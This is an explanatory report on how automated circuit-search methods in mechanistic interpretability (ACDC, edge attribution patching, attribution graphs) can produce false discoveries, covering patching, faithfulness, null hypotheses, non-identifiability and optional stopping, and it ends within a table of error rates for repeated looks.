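# Stopping rules and false discoveries in automated circuit search

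## What is a circuit claim, and how does an automated search reach one?

Automated circuit search is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network computes its outputs. A search program runs many small experiments inside a trained network and returns a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network's computation that the researchers claim produces a given behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Each experiment measures an effect on a limited set of prompts, so chance alone can lead the program to include a part that does nothing for the behaviour, which is a false discovery. The number of false discoveries in a circuit depends on how many parts the program tried, its rule for keeping one, and when the researchers stop the search. Stopping as soon as the results look good produces more false discoveries than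 the error rate of the individual tests suggests.

### The network as a graph

The networks are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. A layer typically holds several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes information within a position. Heads and MLPs read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their outputs back to it, so the input to each is the sum of everything earlier ones added. Researchers can therefore draw the computation as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output.

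Circuit researchers have studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, more than any other. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all, and far more edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges, and other papers give slightly different totals because they define the graph differently. In this report, "component" means anything that a search may keep or drop, including heads, MLPs, edges and the learned features described later.

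A circuit claim is a claim that the subgraph as a whole reproduces the behaviour and that each component in it contributes. A circuit of 68 edges therefore involves 68 claims about individual edges as well as one about the whole subgraph.

### Activation patching

The standard experiment is activation patching, and the standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Before a model picks the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is the logit difference, which measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. For GPT-2 small, it averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

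Testing whether a particular head matters to this preference takes three runs of the model:

1. The clean run uses the original sentence and gives the baseline logit difference.
2. The corrupted run uses a sentence without the crucial information. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The experimenter stores the head's output from this run.
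3. The patched run uses the original sentence again, but the experimenter overwrites the head's output with the stored one and lets the rest of the network compute as usual.

If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 2.0 in the patched run (invented numbers), the head's effect on this sentence is 1.5. One can also patch in the other direction, putting a clean value into the corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that inserting the corrupted value tests whether a component is necessary, while restoring the clean value tests whether it is sufficient.

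A single sentence shows little about the behaviour in general, so researchers average over many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a component's average effect as the expected value over all prompts that elicit the behaviour. This is the estimand, the quantity the experiment is meant to estimate. The average over the 50 or 100 prompts a researcher actually runs is only an estimate of it. The estimand also changes with the choice of corrupted sentence. If the corruption swaps one name for a random one, the experiment measures the model's preference for the right name over a random name, which is a slightly different skill.

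Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which alters only chosen routes out of a head. Three heads in the last layers strongly raised the logit difference, and two lowered it. The team worked backwards from these to assemble a circuit of 26 heads with a readable algorithm, which detects the name that occurs twice, suppresses attention to it, and copies the name that remains. When they knocked out all the heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying it instead. The effect of patching one head therefore depends on the state of the rest of the network.

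To test the circuit as a whole, researchers patch everything outside it and compare what is left with the full model. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component patched. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and a value of 1 means it matches the full network.

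Faithfulness is a weak check on a circuit's individual parts. Adding an idle edge to a faithful circuit doesn't change the score. The score can also miss absent parts. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer. It was about as faithful as their full circuit but did clearly worse in their tests for missing components.

### The ACDC algorithm

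Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that several such projects had followed the same routine: choose a behaviour and a metric, choose the units of the graph, then patch repeatedly to remove whatever is unnecessary. They automated the patching with an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

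ACDC compares the model's predictions with those of a shrinking subgraph. Its usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The user supplies clean prompts, a corrupted partner for each, and a threshold τ (tau). The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. It starts with the full graph G as the current subgraph H and sorts the nodes from output to input.
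2. At the current node it takes one incoming edge and removes it temporarily. A removed edge still carries a value, but the value comes from the corrupted prompt. Call the reduced subgraph H′.
3. It computes the average KL divergence from the full model over all prompts, with and without the edge, and takes the change: D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H).
4. If the change is smaller than τ, the removal becomes permanent. Otherwise the edge goes back.
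5. It moves on to the node's next incoming edge and, once these run out, to the next node towards the input. Whatever remains at the end is the circuit.

Every decision rests on the removals before it, and in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments the order of the edges changed the outcome.

The best-known ACDC result concerns the "Greater-Than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. The run used 100 prompts and a τ of 0.01585, and measured the difference in probability between valid and invalid years instead of the KL divergence.

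The results on the indirect-object task were less clear. On a coarse version of the graph, with 50 prompts and a τ of 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had named. On a finer graph with τ lowered to 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 edges and included some heads that the manual study had not documented. These could be real contributors that people had overlooked, or noise, and ACDC's output doesn't show which. The manual circuit can't settle the question either because, as Conmy and colleagues warn, circuits found by hand probably include extraneous edges and miss more important ones.

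### What searches use now

ACDC is one of the older methods, but researchers still use it. Makou and colleagues used it in 2026 to extract 75 circuits from five models. It is slow because each edge needs its own pass through the model, and some of Conmy and colleagues' larger runs on GPT-2 small took several hours.

Attribution patching replaces most of those passes with a little calculus. The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the metric changes when the activation moves slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the whole distance between the clean and the corrupted activation gives a straight-line estimate of the patching effect:

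effect ≈ (e_corrupt − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

A single backward pass yields the gradients for all edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use this to score every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass, then keep the k edges with the largest scores. They call the method edge attribution patching (EAP). On two of three tasks, EAP recovered the manual circuits better than ACDC did. However, its scores were poor estimates of the real patching effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27).

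One cause of error is that the metric may not respond to small changes around the clean activation. The gradient there is then near zero, and the edge looks unimportant even when patching it would change the output a great deal. To address this, Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points on the line between the corrupted and the clean input. Five points were enough in their experiments. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. The team searched for circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges and extended the search to 2,000 when none of these was faithful.

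EAP-IG has become a common default. According to Makou and colleagues, the version that blends the two inputs has the best average performance on the MIB benchmark. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses EAP-IG to study how steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, makes a model refuse requests. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that with KL divergence as its metric, EAP-IG cannot distinguish edges that push towards the right answer from edges that push away from wrong ones, and can miss components that work against the behaviour. Scores also vary with the prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that filtered out components with unstable contributions did particularly well in a competition on the MIB tasks. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges a model can do without. Barez and colleagues write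 that these usually find sparser circuits, but that their results depend on random initial conditions and training settings.

Other researchers use different units, because a head or an MLP does many unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic train an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's MLPs using "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a concept a person can recognise. For a given prompt, the method then draws an attribution graph, whose edges show how much each active feature contributes directly to later features and to the output. The method holds the model's attention patterns fixed to make these contributions exact. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added an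 explanation of the attention patterns themselves.

A search over features has many more candidates than a search over heads. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders had between 300,000 and 30 million features, while GPT-2 small has 144 heads. About a hundred features are active at each token, so the sentence about Mary and John would involve some 1,400, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds and prunes such graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its example code keeps 80% of the influence through nodes and 95% of the influence through edges.

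An attribution graph describes one prompt, so its edge weights are not averages over a sample. Sampling error arises when someone generalises from the graph to a behaviour. The graph can also misrepresent the model, because the transcoder only approximates the MLPs. When the largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer test model replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs by perturbing features in the original model.

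### What the threshold leaves out

ACDC's τ, EAP's k and circuit-tracer's retained influence are all cutoffs on effect size, and none comes with an error rate. Mueller and colleagues treat the threshold as a hyperparameter, a setting that the user picks, and compare methods at ten circuit sizes so that the choice does not decide the ranking. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it does not estimate how many edges in any one circuit are there by chance.

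The same threshold can be strict or lax depending on how many prompts a search averages over. Suppose an edge has no effect on average, but its measured effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.2 in logit difference. Averaged over 100 prompts, the measurement has a standard error (the typical distance between a sample average and the true mean) of 0.2/√100 = 0.02. A threshold of 0.04 is then two standard errors above zero, and the edge passes by chance about 2% of the time. With 25 prompts, the standard error doubles, so the threshold is only one standard error above zero and the edge passes about 16% of the time. A search over 32,000 such edges would accept roughly 700 false edges with 100 prompts and roughly 5,000 with 25.

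A rule that keeps the top k edges also returns k edges from any network, even one that cannot do the task. As a control, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC and two other methods on a network with scrambled weights. In some settings the other two still found subgraphs that improved the score, which the team took as a sign that those methods are more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

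### The vocabulary of testing

Statistical tests attach an error rate to a decision. Suppose we test whether patching one attention head has a mean effect above 0.05 over all sentences of the type. The null hypothesis, which the test may lead us to reject, is that the mean effect is no larger than 0.05. If 100 sentences give an average effect of 0.09 with a standard error of 0.02, the average is two standard errors above 0.05. The p-value is the probability of an average at least this high if the true mean were 0.05, which here is about 0.02.

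Before the test, the researcher chooses a significance level, often 5%, as the cut-off for the p-value. If the p-value falls below it, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and claims that the head belongs to the circuit. With a 5% cut-off, this happens at most 5% of the time for a head that does not belong, provided that the researcher fixed the number of sentences in advance. The p-value is not the probability that the head is a false discovery.

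Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. If the head's true mean effect is 0.10, the test has about 80% power with 100 sentences. With 25 sentences it has about 35% and would usually miss the head. Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models copy rare and common words by different computations. They report that their test had 80% power only for accuracy differences of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller differences.

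Suppose a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5% level. 24 of them have a true effect of 0.10, and the other 120 sit exactly at 0.05, where the null hypothesis still holds. On average, the tests correctly identify 19 of the 24 and wrongly select 6 of the 120. About a quarter of the roughly 25 selected heads are therefore false positives, even though each test has a false positive rate of only 5%.

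Two error rates describe such a list as a whole. The family-wise error rate is the probability that the list contains at least one false claim. In this example it exceeds 99% if the tests are independent. Holding it to 5% requires much stronger evidence for each head, which reduces power. The false discovery rate (FDR) is more lenient. It is the expected value, over repeated runs, of the false discovery proportion, which is the share of false claims among all claims in one run (zero if the run makes none). Here the FDR is about 24%. If no head had a real effect, every claim would be false and the two rates would be equal. Because the FDR is an average, the share of false claims in any single circuit can differ from it. A search with an FDR of 10% may return no false heads on one set of prompts and three in ten on the next.

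## What would make a circuit claim a false discovery?

A forward pass through a trained network is deterministic. If a researcher patches the same head twice on the sentence about Mary and John, the logit difference falls by the same amount both times, apart from rounding. One could conclude that a patching effect is a fact about the model, that chance plays no part in it, and that false discoveries are therefore impossible.

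Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, accept that a component's effect is exact for a given prompt and its corrupted partner. But circuit claims concern the average effect over all prompts that elicit the behaviour, and a different set of 100 sentences would give a different estimate of that average. When Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts and repeated the search, they got substantially different circuits. Sampling error disappears only if the claim is limited to the prompts the researcher ran.

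### What the experiment estimates

The estimand averages a component's effect over corruptions as well as prompts:

μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)]

Here S(e, x, x′) is the effect of patching component e on the clean prompt x with its value from the corrupted prompt x′, and the expectation is over the joint distribution of x and x′. A claim about μ_e can be false no matter how precisely the researcher measured the effects on 100 prompt pairs.

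The population of prompts is therefore part of the claim. *Interpretability in the Wild* studied sentences with two people. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit that EAP found on two-person sentences had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

The choice of corruption matters as much. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz then replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the preference barely changed. The activations were nearly the same on every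 question. The model relies on this near-constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about a particular capital, such as Paris. Both measurements are right because they estimate different quantities, but it would be a mistake to read the 27% drop as evidence that these neurons store capitals.

A mean can also hide effects that cancel. A head that raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has a mean effect of zero. Some researchers average the absolute change instead, which is zero only if patching leaves the logit difference unchanged on every prompt.

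### Choosing the null hypothesis

In a dense network, a head's mean effect is almost never exactly zero, because its output feeds into later layers and replacing it nearly always shifts the logits a little. The obvious null hypothesis, that the mean effect is exactly zero, is therefore almost always false. Suppose a head has a mean effect of 0.001, against a full logit difference of 3.56, and a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.02, and the effect is too small to detect. With a million prompts, the standard error is 0.0002, so the effect is five standard errors above zero and the test rejects the null hypothesis. Given enough prompts, the same would happen for nearly every head, and the "circuit" would be the whole network. These rejections would be statistically correct, but a list of every head would not explain how the network works.

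A researcher can avoid this by choosing a threshold δ, below which they consider an effect too small to matter, and making the null hypothesis that the effect is below δ. The null hypothesis can also cover everything between −δ and δ, so that the test catches heads that push against the right answer. More prompts then help to separate effects above δ from effects below it. The model doesn't determine whether δ should be 0.04 or 0.05, so the researcher has to justify a number. They also have to fix it before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to put the threshold just below the effects they hope to keep.

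Another option is to compare the circuit with random ones. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the 20 edges that EAP-IG had ranked highest for the concept of animacy, then compared the damage with that from removing each of 100 random sets of 20 edges ranked between 21st and 200th. None of the random sets did as much damage. This is good evidence about the 20 edges as a group but weaker evidence about any one of them, because a set with 15 important edges and five unimportant ones would also easily do more damage than random sets.

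Yavuz's second experiment shows how large that gap can be. The question was a riddle about The Lion King whose answer, Scar, depends on first identifying the film's main character, Simba. Patching 12 selected neurons with their values from the simpler question made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba". The patch reversed the model's preference in ten of 11 such riddles, while patching random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. On the Lion King riddle, four neurons were enough to reverse the preference.

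Beating random circuits is also a weak test. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. On five of the six tasks, removing the circuit clearly hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs. But when the circuits were found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit hurt accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing circuits from other tasks. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared most of their MLPs. The comparison with random sets can support a claim to have found components that matter for addition, but a claim to have found the circuit *for addition* has to pass the comparison with other tasks' circuits.

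One can also run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and check whether the trained network gives a better result. This null hypothesis concerns the method as much as the circuit, and its main advocates base their argument on an example involving a dead fish, described below.

### Five tests on six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned several of these comparisons into formal tests and applied them to six circuits from the literature. Two come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a hand-written program into transformer weights, so the right circuit is known in advance. Two more, the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits, are in GPT-2 small. The last two are in toy transformers. One is an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier ("Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs"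 should continue with "ley"), and the other fills in variable names in Python documentation.

The five tests work as follows:

1. Equivalence compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
2. Independence patches the circuit and runs the rest of the network. The null hypothesis is that the score of this remainder is statistically independent of the full model's score, as it should be if nothing relevant to the task is left.
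3. Minimality removes one edge of the circuit and measures the average absolute change in score. For comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, assume that it does nothing, and remove one of its edges. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's edge has a larger effect than more than 90% of these random edges.
4. Sufficiency compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits. The null hypothesis is that it beats fewer than 90% of them.
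5. Partial necessity compares the damage from knocking out the circuit with the damage from knocking out random ones. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's removal is worse at most 90% of the time.

Shi and colleagues used a significance level of 5%. For the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, they drew 100 random circuits by walking at random from the input to the output and collecting edges until they had enough. At that level, a candidate must beat at least 96 of the random circuits to pass.

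| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | disputed |
| Sufficiency: size of random circuits it beats, as a share of the model | not reported | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the rest of the network | not reported | pass | pass | pass | pass |
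| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the whole network | not reported | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The Tracr circuits reproduce their models exactly, so every prompt is a tie and the equivalence test cannot run. Shi and colleagues count them as passing by construction. The entry for the docstring circuit is disputed because the paper's main text lists the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the random ones.

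None of the four circuits people found in trained models matched its model's performance. The indirect-object circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, and the others did so on 3% to 10%. All four were still far from random, and the two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

But many of their edges seem unnecessary. Shi and colleagues removed edges one at a time, starting with those that had the smallest effect. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The removed edges are the first candidates for false discoveries.

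In the knockout tests on both GPT-2 circuits, patching the entire model with corrupted values did less damage than patching the circuit alone. This did not happen when the team set activations to zero instead. They concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit, especially when the replacement values come from corrupted prompts.

### Passing because the test is weak

In the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the desired property. A circuit passes when the test fails to find a fault, and a test with little data finds few faults, so a researcher who wants a good result has an incentive to run few prompts. For example, the indirect-object circuit's win rate of 24% is far outside the permitted range of 40% to 60%. But on ten prompts, a circuit like it would win about two, which gives a p-value of 0.18 by Shi and colleagues'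 formula, and the circuit would pass. With 24 wins on 100 prompts, the p-value is well under 0.01 and the circuit fails.

This makes the induction circuit's success on the independence test, with a p-value of 0.67, hard to interpret. Knocking out the circuit may have removed everything relevant to the task, or the dataset of only 40 sequences may have been too small to reveal what remained. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

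In the minimality test, correcting for multiple comparisons makes the problem worse. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which holds the family-wise error rate at 5%. But a rejection in this test means that an edge is judged idle, so the correction limits the probability of wrongly judging even one useful edge idle. It does not limit the number of idle edges that stay in the circuit, and it makes each of them more likely to stay because a rejection now requires stronger evidence.

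If each edge in a 50-edge circuit is compared with 100 random edges, the test without the correction flags an edge that beats 84 or fewer of them. The correction lowers that limit to 79, so an edge that beats only 80 of 100 supposedly idle edges is not flagged. Shi and colleagues used 1,000 to 10,000 random edges, which narrows the gap between the corrected and uncorrected limits. With 10,000, the corrected limit is about 89%.

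Limiting false circuit claims requires reversing the test. The null hypothesis should be that the edge has no more effect than an idle one, and the edge should enter the circuit only if the data reject this. The Bonferroni correction would then keep the probability of including even one idle edge at or below 5%. The sufficiency and partial necessity tests are already set up this way, but each gives only one result for the whole circuit.

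Even the reversed test would leave out the error that comes from using a limited set of prompts. The minimality, sufficiency and partial necessity tests account for chance variation in which random edges or circuits are drawn, but they treat the scores on the available prompts as exact. Drawing 10,000 random edges instead of 1,000 makes the comparison more precise, but it gives no information about how the circuit would do on new prompts.

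### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and found directions in its activations that correlated significantly with whether a review was positive (at the 5% level, without correction). A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, also predicted the sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. The network had learned nothing, so neither result can reflect a learned mechanism.

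The team left out the correction on purpose and expect that the correlations would not survive it. They consider other cases harder, namely those in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. For these they propose a test. The researcher runs the full analysis on the trained network and records a score T, then repeats everything on B copies with random weights. The p-value is

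p = (1 + number of random copies scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were just another draw from the random ones, this p-value would fall below 5% at most 5% of the time, whatever the value of B. B only sets the smallest possible p-value, which is 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 copies and 1/101 (about 0.0099) with 100.

The team applied the test to probes, with 100 random copies in each case. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted film-review sentiment better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. The random copies do well because the words themselves carry much of this information, and it survives a pass through random layers. In a third experiment, the team predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, another small language model. The word embeddings alone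 explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, but the trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones.

Similar results exist for learned features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, trained on models with up to 7 billion parameters and on randomised versions of those models. Automated scores for how well the features can be explained were broadly similar for both.

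For circuits, this null hypothesis would extend the control that Conmy and colleagues ran on a network with scrambled weights. In a random network, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is close to zero. The usual faithfulness ratio divides by this difference, so it can take almost any value, and the researcher would need another score, such as the circuit's raw logit difference. The researcher would also have to run the full search on every random copy, and would get one p-value for the whole result and none for the individual edges.

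### Several circuits that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an interpretability finding can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or the analysis lacks a correction for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly, for instance because no small set of heads reproduces the behaviour.
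- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between estimand and claim: the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for instance by showing that a probe can read a concept from the activations and concluding that the network computes it.

The random-BERT demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch. The team regards non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems and gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X. If everything outside a proposed circuit is set to 0, the circuit with only A still gives the right output every time, as do the circuit with only B and the circuit with both. Preferring small circuits doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

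If two nodes carry the same signal, ACDC would keep whichever it tested last. Removing the first changes nothing because the other still carries the signal, but removing the second then destroys the output. Patching each node separately in the intact network would show no effect, so a search that relied on this test would discard both.

Different interventions can settle this case. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 makes the real network output 1, but the explanation that contains only B incorrectly predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every such intervention correctly. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

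In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternative explanations in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, each with an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. In further experiments with different network sizes and random seeds, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the sparsest circuit did not single one out. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Large language models learn far more than four tasks, so these toy results might not carry over to them.

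GPT-2 also seems to have more than one circuit for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for indirect-object circuits with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier finds. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name on every test sentence with everything else in the network set to zero. The two shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both, which is close to what chance would produce. Even without the penalty, 20 runs from different random starting points had only 20 edges in common.

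Chen and colleagues also prove that such alternatives must exist under certain assumptions. If the model's output is roughly a sum of contributions from its edges, a large network has so many subsets of edges that some very different subsets have nearly the same sum. When the output favors the right answer by a clear margin, the small differences between these sums do not change the answer.

The last step depends on a lenient criterion. Choosing the right name is much easier than reproducing the model's full set of probabilities. When Chen and colleagues used a search method that tries to match those probabilities, the two least similar circuits shared 34% of their edges. When the search aimed only for the right answer, the two least similar circuits shared 6%. A stricter definition of success thus leaves fewer circuits to choose from, though still more than one.

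There is also evidence that the alternative circuits share the edges that matter most for performance. Makou and colleagues found that their 75 circuits differed in structure but were interchangeable in function, and that a core of edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. Chen and colleagues found 11 common edges that reached over 90% accuracy on their own, and three that reached 86.7%. When they barred those three edges, the search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task, but it did find good ones for each of the two word orders separately ("Mary and John ... John gave" and "John and Mary ... John gave"). Whether the core is indispensable therefore depends on the population of prompts.

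### What an error rate can cover

Controlling error rates addresses only the estimation error that comes from sampling and repeated testing. A 5% error rate for one corruption and one threshold is not guaranteed to hold if either changes.

A circuit claim can be false even when the test behind it is valid, because the test may measure something other than what the claim is about. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports an experiment that ran each search method 30 times per task, with 100 prompts per run, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. In some pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. For one method, when faithfulness was measured by setting removed parts to zero, choosing the circuit with the better score in these pairs reduced agreement with the model's answers by an average of 11.75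 percentage points. More prompts would make such a score more precise but would not fix this mismatch. A better null hypothesis can help, as the comparison with other tasks' circuits did for Li and Subramani.

An error rate also cannot fix misspecification or non-identifiability. Even with unlimited data, the networks that compute XOR would have dozens of perfect circuits. In their XOR study, Méloux and colleagues discuss one response, which is to stop asking for a unique explanation and judge each one by whether it helps to predict or control the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

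When an edge appears in one faithful circuit but not in another, the claim that it belongs to *the* circuit may be neither true nor false. A claim about a specific experiment is either true or false, so an error rate can apply to it. For example, in the network with two copies of X, patching A changes the output when B is patched but not when B is intact. A component is then a false discovery if its mean effect does not exceed the stated threshold for the stated prompts and corruption, with the rest of the network in the stated condition. By this definition, two circuits with no edges in common can both be free of false discoveries.

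## How does stopping when the results look good create false circuits?

Even a well-chosen null hypothesis gives little protection if the researcher decides when to stop by looking at the results. A test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of 5% only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts beforehand. A circuit search offers three opportunities to stop because the results look good:

- Within one test, the researcher adds prompts until a component's effect is significant.
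- Across settings, the researcher changes the threshold or the circuit size until faithfulness reaches a target.
- Across whole searches, the researcher changes the dataset, the metric or the units of the graph and starts again until the circuit is satisfying.

In each case, the work stops after a lucky result but continues after an unlucky one, so lucky results appear in the final circuit more often than they should.

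### Adding prompts until an effect is significant

Suppose a head is idle, meaning its mean effect is zero. To test whether the effect differs from zero, a researcher divides the average measured effect by its standard error to get a z-score. The effect is significant at the 5% level if the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the researcher decides in advance to use 100 prompts, the idle head's effect will be significant 5% of the time.

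Now suppose the z-score after 100 prompts is 1.7. The researcher adds ten prompts and tests all 110 together. Although the head does nothing, the new z-score has a 13% chance of exceeding 1.96. If it falls short, the researcher can add ten more. Each inspection of the results, called a look, is another chance of a false positive. A z-score above 1.96 might drop back below it with more prompts, but the researcher has already stopped.

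Successive looks are correlated because each one includes all the earlier prompts. The correlation between the z-scores after m prompts and after a larger number n is √(m/n). Between 100 and 110 prompts it is 0.95, so adding one small batch rarely changes whether the result is significant. Between 100 and 10,000 prompts it is only 0.1, so the later z-score is almost independent of the earlier one. Every further hundredfold increase gives another nearly independent z-score, with about a 5% chance of a false positive. There is no limit to the number of such increases, so the z-score of an idle head eventually crosses any fixed threshold with probability 1.

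The highest peaks of the running z-score grow without limit, but extremely slowly. According to a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm, they grow roughly like √(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of prompts. This is about 2.1 for ten thousand prompts, 2.3 for a million and 2.6 for a trillion.

Nobody runs infinitely many prompts, so the error rate after a realistic number of looks is more useful. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated it in 1969. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reprints their figures for normally distributed data: 19.4% for 10 looks, 24.8% for 20, 32.0% for 50 and 37.4% for 100. The table below gives a longer list from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978), which agrees with these figures. Its last column shows the error rate for the same number of independent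 tests.

| Looks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive | Same number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | over 99.9% |

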